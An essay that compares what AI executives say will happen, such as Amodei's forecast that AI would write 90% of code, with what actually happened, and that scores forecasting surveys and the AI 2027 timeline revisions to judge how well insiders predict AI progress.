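METR needed eleven weeks and confidential records to estimate how much AI speeds up one company. Most people learn what insiders expect from interviews and conference talks, where executives can give dates without showing any evidence. Dario Amodei made one of the best-known predictions on 10 March 2025, when he said AI would soon be writing 90% of code.

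### What Amodei said

At a Council on Foreign Relations event, transcribed in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the host asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

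He added that a programmer would still have to specify what an app should do, decide on the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they still had those tasks to do, but he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. The second forecast is almost impossible to score because it was hedged with "may". The first has a number and a date but no probability, and it is unclear whose code Amodei meant by "the code" or how to count it. In the same talk, he gave a probability of 70% to 80% for a much vaguer forecast, that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer.

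### Code outside Anthropic

The question was about jobs in general, so Amodei probably meant all professional programming. If so, he was badly wrong. In September 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production.

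A chatbot's digest of surveys is weak evidence, but the other figures are similarly low. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a smaller share elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive put the company's share at about 30% in April 2025. Google reported a share of about 25% for its internal code in late 2024, according to AI Productivity. The Google and Microsoft figures predate the deadline, so they indicate where large software companies started, not where they were by September. The companies may also count differently, since one might call a line AI-generated if a programmer accepted an automatic suggestion for the rest of it, and another might not.

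In a study of Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a proportion of projects on GitHub as in late 2025. But a project with some agent activity can still consist mostly of code that people wrote.

### Code at Anthropic

Amodei later defended the forecast by pointing to his own company, Anthropic. The table lists the shares that people have given for it. Merged code is code that programmers have added to the shared codebase, so it excludes drafts and single-use scripts.

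| Date | Source of the figure | What it covers | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Merged code | Low single digits |
| September 2025 | Amodei | Code written at Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Amodei | Code at Anthropic, then only "many teams" | 90% |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Lines of merged code, whole company | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | Code across the company | "Pretty much 100%" |
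| January 2026 | Company spokesperson | Code across the company | 70% to 90% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code | More than 80% |

In October 2025 Amodei told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Its evidence includes private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check. Another Anthropic employee had made the 90% claim at a conference, and Redwood Research considers that claim simply false. If so, insiders were wrong about a current fact at their own company, which should be much easier to get right than a forecast.

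AI's share of code depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research thinks that counting all code that was of any use, such as scripts that run once, AI's share in October was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. But people don't usually count code this broadly when they talk about how much an engineer has written.

Claude probably reached 90% of Anthropic's code around the spring of 2026, about a year after Amodei's forecast, although Anthropic's figure for May 2026 is only "more than 80%". *When AI builds itself* also reports that the amount of code merged per engineer had risen eightfold since 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, people were writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024, which is hard to believe when some Anthropic engineers say they no longer write any. If people wrote no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share was at least 87.5%, and if they wrote half as much,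 it was about 94%. The two reported figures may not cover quite the same people or code. Redwood Research had guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months.

Even if Redwood Research's estimate is taken at face value, this miss is modest evidence against Amodei's judgement, about as much as a single wrong call by a weather forecaster who had said rain was likely. Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of failure. The writer had expected the prediction to fail, and estimates having beaten Amodei by a little over one "bit". A forecaster wins one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster gave it, so the writer would have given failure a probability somewhat above 70%. The writer didn't record that number in advance.

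The Anthropic figure also helps explain the much larger miss elsewhere. Amodei attributes delays at other companies to diffusion. In Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that individual developers and start-ups adopt products like Claude Code many months before a large company that sells food, because the large company has to involve its lawyers and arrange access for everyone. Patel suspected that people blame diffusion when a model can't do the work. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's files and messages in minutes, and companies hire people all the time.

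In the autumn of 2025, AI wrote perhaps 20% to 25% of production code across the industry and about 50% at Anthropic. The forecast of 90% was therefore 65 to 70 points too high for the industry and about 40 points too high for Anthropic, where staff had early access to Claude and strong reasons to use it. Slow adoption by customers probably explains less than half of the industry-wide error, although both estimates are rough and Anthropic's engineers also needed time to change their habits.

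### Lines of code and finished work

Patel also objected that the number of lines is a poor measure of productivity, since compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in one sense. Amodei agreed and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

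He described a series of harder milestones that follow AI writing 90% of lines of code. The first is AI writing 100%, which he thinks makes a big difference to productivity. The next is AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, and then all of them. He said engineers could still move to higher-level work at that point, so a 90% fall in demand for them is a later milestone.

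This defence is fair, since he had originally listed the work that programmers would keep. But he told Patel that he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", when it was nearly eleven. The error is probably innocent, but it makes the miss look smaller, because a forecast made in May or June 2025 could have come true as late as December without missing its deadline.

By the harder tests, AI was far below 90% when the deadline passed. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. That implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025, two months after the deadline. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so the absolute rates could be off. Many employees also thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

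Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of lines of code, engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value. A reader replied that engineers at a good company are still responsible for the code they merge, and said they would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The poll result is closer to the reader's number, but it is self-reported, and people have misjudged their own gains before.

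Amodei has since given deadlines for the harder tests. Nolan reports that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all software engineering work from start to finish. Within weeks he told Patel that end-to-end coding would take one or two years. His latest date had moved from January 2027 to early 2028, and he mentioned no setback that would explain the change. More likely than not, dates that executives give in conversation are only accurate to within a factor of two, though he may have had slightly different tasks in mind.

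In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger John Gruber returns to Amodei's forecast, which he had marked in his calendar in March 2025 because he expected to laugh at it a year later. When he revisited it, he thought Amodei hadn't been exactly right, but that Amodei's main fault was putting the forecast too simply.

### Agents in the workforce

Sam Altman's best-known deadline is vaguer. In January 2025 he wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies", VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, soon said he expected ChatGPT to do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

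A year later, Newport treated the prediction as a failure in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* That seems right for companies in general, since most executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity or employment. But Altman wrote only of the "first" agents. Claude Code was already selling well by October 2025, and Anthropic's output of code per engineer began to climb that year. The forecast came true if one software company is enough, but not if the typical company has to notice a difference. Altman never specified which he meant, and because he wrote "may", neither outcome would have proved him wrong.

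On 2 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff at a meeting that the development of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, is based on a recording of the meeting. He said executives were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code when they planned a reorganisation in January and February. In May Meta laid off about 10% of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams that focus on AI. He said these bets "haven't come to fruition yet".

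Public measures don't show agents stalling in those months. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose slightly faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. Growth can be fast without accelerating, so Zuckerberg may have described the trend correctly but expected too much. He may also have been judging how much agents had changed work at Meta. There he was as much a customer as an insider, because Meta had to fit Claude Code, another company's product, into its own routines.

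Nobody outside Meta knows how much acceleration he had expected, so outsiders can't tell how far progress fell short. He also had a motive to blame the technology for a reorganisation that had gone badly. Still, his admission of slow progress is more believable than a boast would have been, because it was awkward for a company that may spend $145 billion on AI infrastructure in a year. He now expects more significant benefits within three to six months of the meeting, or by January 2027 at the latest, but he didn't define "significant".

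### The case for giving insiders less weight

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argue that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI. They were responding to a sudden change of opinion among industry leaders, who had said for years that larger models would keep bringing large gains. In late 2024 news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, and many of these leaders began to put their hopes in models that compute for longer before answering.

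The essay's main charge is that insiders have a commercial interest in what they predict. Its example is Ilya Sutskever, who promoted scaling at OpenAI when the company needed money to build larger models. After he founded a start-up with much less money than its rivals, he said the field needed new discoveries. His change of mind may have been sincere, but in both jobs his opinion was also the one most likely to attract investors.

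Narayanan and colleagues also think insiders have a poor record, and cite a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars. One famous failure can't establish how often insiders are wrong, and Narayanan and colleagues say a systematic study of ten years of insiders' predictions would be worth doing.

They also don't accept that technical expertise gives insiders much of an advantage. Universities have as many experts, they say, and most AI forecasts are crude extrapolations that don't require deep expertise. They argue that business and social conditions matter at least as much, and that technical people tend to be overconfident because they neglect these conditions. The claim about universities is too strong for some questions, since few academics have trained a model at the largest scale. It works better for forecasts of adoption, where knowing how to train a model helps little.

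The change of opinion that prompted the essay now reflects better on the insiders than it did then. The best ECI score has kept rising at a steady rate. In December 2024 the best agent scored 38% on CORE-Bench, the essay writers' own test of whether AI can reproduce published research, and Anthropic says models have since saturated it. The insiders were wrong about which method would work but right that progress would continue. Narayanan and colleagues had also expected rapid gains in the short term, but thought it impossible to know what would follow.

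Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues predicted that models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both happened at about the right time, but he chose this example after the fact, so it doesn't show how many of their other predictions failed.

### How far ahead insiders can see

Narayanan and colleagues concede that insiders know how unreleased models perform. They say this puts insiders "at most a few months" ahead, because several companies have models close to the best and some release theirs openly. They consider this lead minor in a three-year forecast.

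Known delays between internal use and release mostly support this estimate:

| Model | Internal | Public | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Ready before ChatGPT's launch | Delayed for safety reasons | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| o3 | Results presented in December 2024 | April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff using it by March 2026 | April 2026 | At least a few weeks |

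Outsiders know about these models, but a company can hide a longer lead by never releasing a model. METR's evidence included three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training within about the previous four months. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lead is worth about 5 points, which is less than the jump from the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Four months is most of a six-month forecast but only a ninth of a three-year one, so insiders should do best with short deadlines like Amodei's. He missed his anyway. When he spoke, Anthropic was about ten weeks from releasing Claude Opus 4, so he had probably seen early versions of models that customers would be using when the deadline arrived. Knowing how good those models were evidently wasn't enough to predict how much of the code they would write.

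One reason, Amodei said in the same talk, is that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a company has deployed it to a million people, although researchers and governments can test it in advance. On this view, insiders with early access see a sample of a model's behaviour, but much of the relevant evidence arrives only when outsiders start to use it. The people who tested ChatGPT before its launch had the same problem.

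Narayanan and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate what companies know. They write that whistleblowers who came forward after years of hints about secret knowledge mostly relied on the same speculation about AI's dangers as everyone else. METR's assessment is a partial exception, because unreleased models and internal records changed its estimate of how fast one company was progressing. But that knowledge concerned the recent past, and outside researchers needed months to extract it.

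### Other people's jobs

In the earlier *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many researchers sincerely believe their predictions but don't know what other professions do. They compare a technologist who says AI will make a profession obsolete to an inventor of the typewriter who announces the end of journalists. An outsider sees the journalist typing, but doesn't see them deciding whom to call and what to believe.

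They also blame the field's experience in advertising and product recommendations, where machine learning first succeeded commercially and a wrong answer does little harm. Researchers therefore got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a benchmark. In medicine or driving, one failure can be catastrophic, and most of the work is handling rare cases that nobody anticipated.

Programming should be the exception, because AI researchers write code. This may be why Amodei's forecast for Anthropic was late by months rather than decades. His critics can still object that programmers at a bank do a different job from those at Anthropic, since they may have to work with twenty-year-old systems, get approval for new tools and account for every change. A forecaster who generalised from the engineers around him would expect the rest of the industry to catch up much too soon. Cherny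 made the same kind of forecast in January 2026, when he wrote that most of the industry would see figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months", and that similar figures for other computer work would follow.

### Why public statements are a biased sample

Even if every executive were honest, the average of their public forecasts could differ greatly from the average of what they believe. Suppose ten insiders privately expect some milestone in 6, 8, 10 and so on up to 24 months. If only the three who expect it soonest think their forecast is worth sharing publicly, the average public forecast is 8 months, while the average for all ten is 15.

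People with striking forecasts have more reason to speak, and conferences have more reason to invite them. Someone who expects little change has no news to offer, and an employee who thinks the chief executive is too optimistic will rarely say so in public. Zuckerberg's doubts became public only because somebody recorded a private meeting.

Companies also choose when to publish, and a company whose figure had fallen could have published nothing. Anthropic released its figure of more than 80% in June 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, as Nolan (2026) noted. But self-interest doesn't explain everything Anthropic says, because it also called for an industry-wide pause in AI development at the time, which was unlikely to attract investors.

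Journalists then drop many of the qualifications. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, but VentureBeat wrote "will" in its heading. Amodei corrected himself to "many teams", but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East applied the figure to the whole company in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, and wrote "most teams" in the article. Redwood Research holds Amodei mainly responsible because he made the false statement first and didn't clearly retract it.

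For these reasons, Redwood Research trusts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards much more than spoken remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Several people check a system card before it is published, and it can include definitions of what is being counted. The writer also worries that scoring Amodei's forecast will discourage executives from making specific predictions that anyone can check. Executives could avoid the risk of ridicule that comes with a forecast like "90% in six months" by saying only that AI "may" transform work soon, which can never be proved wrong.

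## Forecasts recorded in advance and scored afterwards

Executives choose which predictions to make in public and which to bring up again later. Forecasting surveys limit this selectivity because everyone answers the same questions by a deadline and the organisers score all the answers. Participants in recent surveys predicted benchmark scores fairly well one year ahead, but their forecasts were often too low over longer periods and far too low for AI companies' revenue. It's much harder to tell whether insiders forecast better than other people, because the organisers rarely report insiders' answers separately.

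### A survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, counts 421 participants, most of them recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all participants thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

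Five survey questions were about the best score on a benchmark related to AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. Cybench's tasks come from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld's are simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI presented while the survey was open.

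| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96 |

Epoch AI calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it first reported the actual score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only seven points too high, but forecasters expected nearly twice the gain that models made.

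The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. About a third of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered before o3 appeared, when the best score was 2%. Their median was about 30% too low and the median of those who answered later was about 10% too high, so the errors largely cancelled out.

Epoch AI looked for the causes of the other misses in explanations that a few dozen forecasters wrote. On Cybench, many said the tasks seemed hard but did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Laboratory staff should be better at predicting what gets published, since they know what their employers are willing to release.

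On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies trained models specifically for them, and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly towards saturation. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the best score stopped at 81%. But all the models it had run solved only 87% of the problems between them, so to reach 88%, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of them combined.

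Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI thinks forecasters mainly underestimated how much a model could help people without expertise to create a biological threat.

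### The miss on revenue

The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue run rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters expected very fast AI progress, so general scepticism about AI can't explain the error.

Part of the gap between the median forecast and the outcome came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have closed roughly 40% of the gap.

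Some people may also have forecast full-year revenue instead of the annualised run rate, but Epoch AI doubts this mattered much. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to the run rate and only two to full-year revenue, though the rest were vague.

The companies also grew faster than people expected. Many forecasters extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but total revenue rose 4.8-fold. Anthropic started with about one-seventh of the revenue and grew tenfold, which accounts for more than half of the gap between threefold growth and the actual total. A forecaster who extrapolated the total could easily miss this, because a small company that is growing much faster than a large one barely affects the total at first.

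Forecasters could also give 80% ranges, and between 111 and 149 people gave usable ones for each question. About 80% of these ranges should contain the outcome. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% did, but on revenue only 58% did, so the revenue forecasts were too confident as well as too low. Forecasters overestimated public concern. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

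AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and added questions about how much AI speeds up work. Most of its questions can't be scored until the year ends, but a forecast of two- or threefold revenue growth already looks too low again. By October, Anthropic's estimated run rate was $80 billion, and OpenAI had started the year at about $20 billion, so the total must have more than tripled unless OpenAI's sales collapsed.

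### The 2022 tournament

One-year forecasts leave little time for surprises. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts over periods ranging from a couple of years to most of a century. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting on many subjects. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

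Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

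The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts gave an AI winning gold nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though they still thought it very unlikely. The experts' forecast therefore scores almost two "bits" better on the scale that Redwood Research used for Amodei's forecast.

If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts would have given the combination about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But the outcomes weren't independent, because someone who underestimated language models in general would have been too low on all four. The results in the table are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

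Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was still no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

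Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy scored an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, after 69 of its 111 questions had been settled, and found no evidence of bias in either direction. Outcomes were spread fairly evenly across the predicted ranges, whereas most would have been near the top if forecasters had consistently expected too little. Some benchmarks may have been easier to extrapolate than others.

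### A panel on time horizons

The institute now regularly surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and one early result resembled the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed.

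Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By then, models had already made most of the progress that experts expected for the whole year.

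An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean a doubling about every seven months. At the faster rate METR had found for the 50% horizon since 2024, the figure would reach about 11 hours by then. The panel seems to have given the recent trend little weight.

Experts were even more cautious about later years. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which means the horizon would take three or four years after 2026 to slightly more than double. Superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The two expert medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view, but anyone who believed both would have to expect a severe slowdown.

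The institute's figures also weaken the case that Claude Mythos Preview was a sudden jump. They imply the 80% horizon only doubled, whereas Naam's figures imply it quadrupled. The two starting figures may refer to different models.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Most forecasters in these surveys answered a fixed list of questions, but the AI Futures Project wrote a narrative scenario. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates its own research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known writer, used to work at OpenAI.

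In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of real progress covers about eight months of the scenario.

The result depends on how the group combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged across categories instead of weighting each prediction equally. Equal weighting would have produced a pace of 75%, or 84% with a median. The group explains its choice and publishes the individual grades, but it graded its own predictions.

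Its largest misses and successes resemble those of the AI Digest survey. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified reaching 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It did much better than the survey on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company, against about $20 billion for OpenAI. (OpenAI grew more predictably than Anthropic, so this was probably an easier question.)

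The group's forecast of time horizons looks either accurate or too fast, depending on which version is scored. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central version of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally published. That graph contained an error, so readers who relied on it got a less accurate forecast than the group meant to make.

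The AI 2027 group's forecasts have moved much later since it published its scenario. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicted when a company would develop a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's team considered 2027 the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, although some members expected it later, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian article. A new model in December 2025 forecast an "automated coder" for May 2031, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

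| Forecast made | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, team's most likely year | Fully autonomous coding | 2027 |
| December 2025, group's model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| Early 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026, all the writers | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

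Small changes in the assumptions caused much of this movement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The horizon must double ten times to grow from about two hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours, which takes 55 months at the slower rate and 40 at the faster one. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed about another six months.

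By August the group was looking for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Their favourite alternative starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and estimates how often that gain doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, for example, the gain is 0.5. This method avoids relying on a milestone that is hard to define, but the speedup is hard to measure, since programmers have misjudged their own speed before.

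The latest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put it five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI.

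This change looks large for the evidence behind it. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and the scenario would still be well ahead of reality. The writers admit that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Thezvi agrees with the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

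Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice. But a central date that can move by more than a year between spring and autumn can't be accurate to within a few months, even after the latest update.

### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Futures Project changed its milestones as well as its dates, which makes its forecasts harder to compare. The research group AI Impacts took more care to keep its 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers comparable. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that both surveys asked the same questions and defined an expert as someone who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Only 45 of the about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so any change in the answers could partly reflect who replied.

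Even when the questions are identical, their wording limits what the answers can mean. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was about 120 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. Respondents may have pictured laboratory tests when asked about tasks and actual workplaces when asked about occupations, in which case the gap would partly reflect the difference between capability and adoption. But the questions were about what machines could do, and a gap of 75 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

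The form of the question also affects the forecast. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the probability that it would happen by a particular year. The second form tended to produce later dates.

LEAP had a similar problem with a question about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute first reported that experts gave slow progress a 28% chance. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that respondents had estimated which scenario would best match reality, and the institute agreed to correct its report. A scenario can be the best match and still be wrong in many details, so 28% isn't the experts' estimate of the chance that the slow scenario will come true as written.

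Scoring introduces more disagreement. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one person counted translation at the level of bilingual humans as achieved, based on a few quick tests of ChatGPT, but the scorer did not. They also disagreed about the computer game StarCraft, where Google DeepMind's system beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. When a survey has only a few dozen milestones, a handful of these decisions can determine whether forecasters look too optimistic or too cautious.

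### Whether insiders did better

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's account of how it built LEAP, says the panel includes technical staff at leading AI companies. Most of the panel's forecasts are more cautious than what the heads of those companies say in public. This suggests executives' statements aren't typical of expert opinion, but it doesn't suggest that staff at those companies generally disagree with their executives.

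LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom only 57 are from industry. The rest are 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists and 60 economists. If all 57 from industry gave higher forecasts than everyone else, the median for the whole group would be the 63rd percentile of the other 220 forecasts, which might be only slightly above the median of those 220. Insiders could therefore have little effect on the published median even if they all agreed and were correct. Some of the 57 may not work at a company that trains large models.

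The AI Digest results don't identify laboratory staff. Kokotajlo did well, ranking 41st of 413 overall and 8th of the 138 people who answered before o3, but he had left OpenAI by then, and the AI Futures Project reported ranks only for staff who chose to share their names. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group forecast the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, so there was no sign that people who expected faster progress were better at forecasting the next year.

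The 2022 tournament comes closest to testing whether knowledge of a field helps. Its AI experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI. Its climate experts, however, were more wrong than superforecasters about climate technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity ($ per kg) | 3.50 | 4.50 | 7.50 |
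| Carbon dioxide captured from air (million tonnes a year) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI, which moved quickly, but less accurate for climate technology, which didn't. Over all the questions in their own fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters. Experts may therefore know more about their field but also expect too much progress, so whether they outperform superforecasters depends on how fast the field moves. Four AI questions and two climate questions are too few to be confident of this. Academic experts also usually have no access to unreleased models.

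Such access would clearly have helped with at least one question. When LEAP asked about time horizons in April 2026, Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since at least March. Anyone who had seen it handle long tasks would have had good reason to expect more than 3.4 hours by December. LEAP hasn't published laboratory staff's answers separately, so it's unknown whether they forecast better.

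Insiders may also have avoided the question, because an employee who knows an unpublished result might break a confidentiality agreement by forecasting it accurately. The insiders who did answer would then be those who knew least about that result. A fairer test would have laboratory staff and outside forecasters answer the same questions on the same day, in sealed forecasts that the organisers open only once the results are public.
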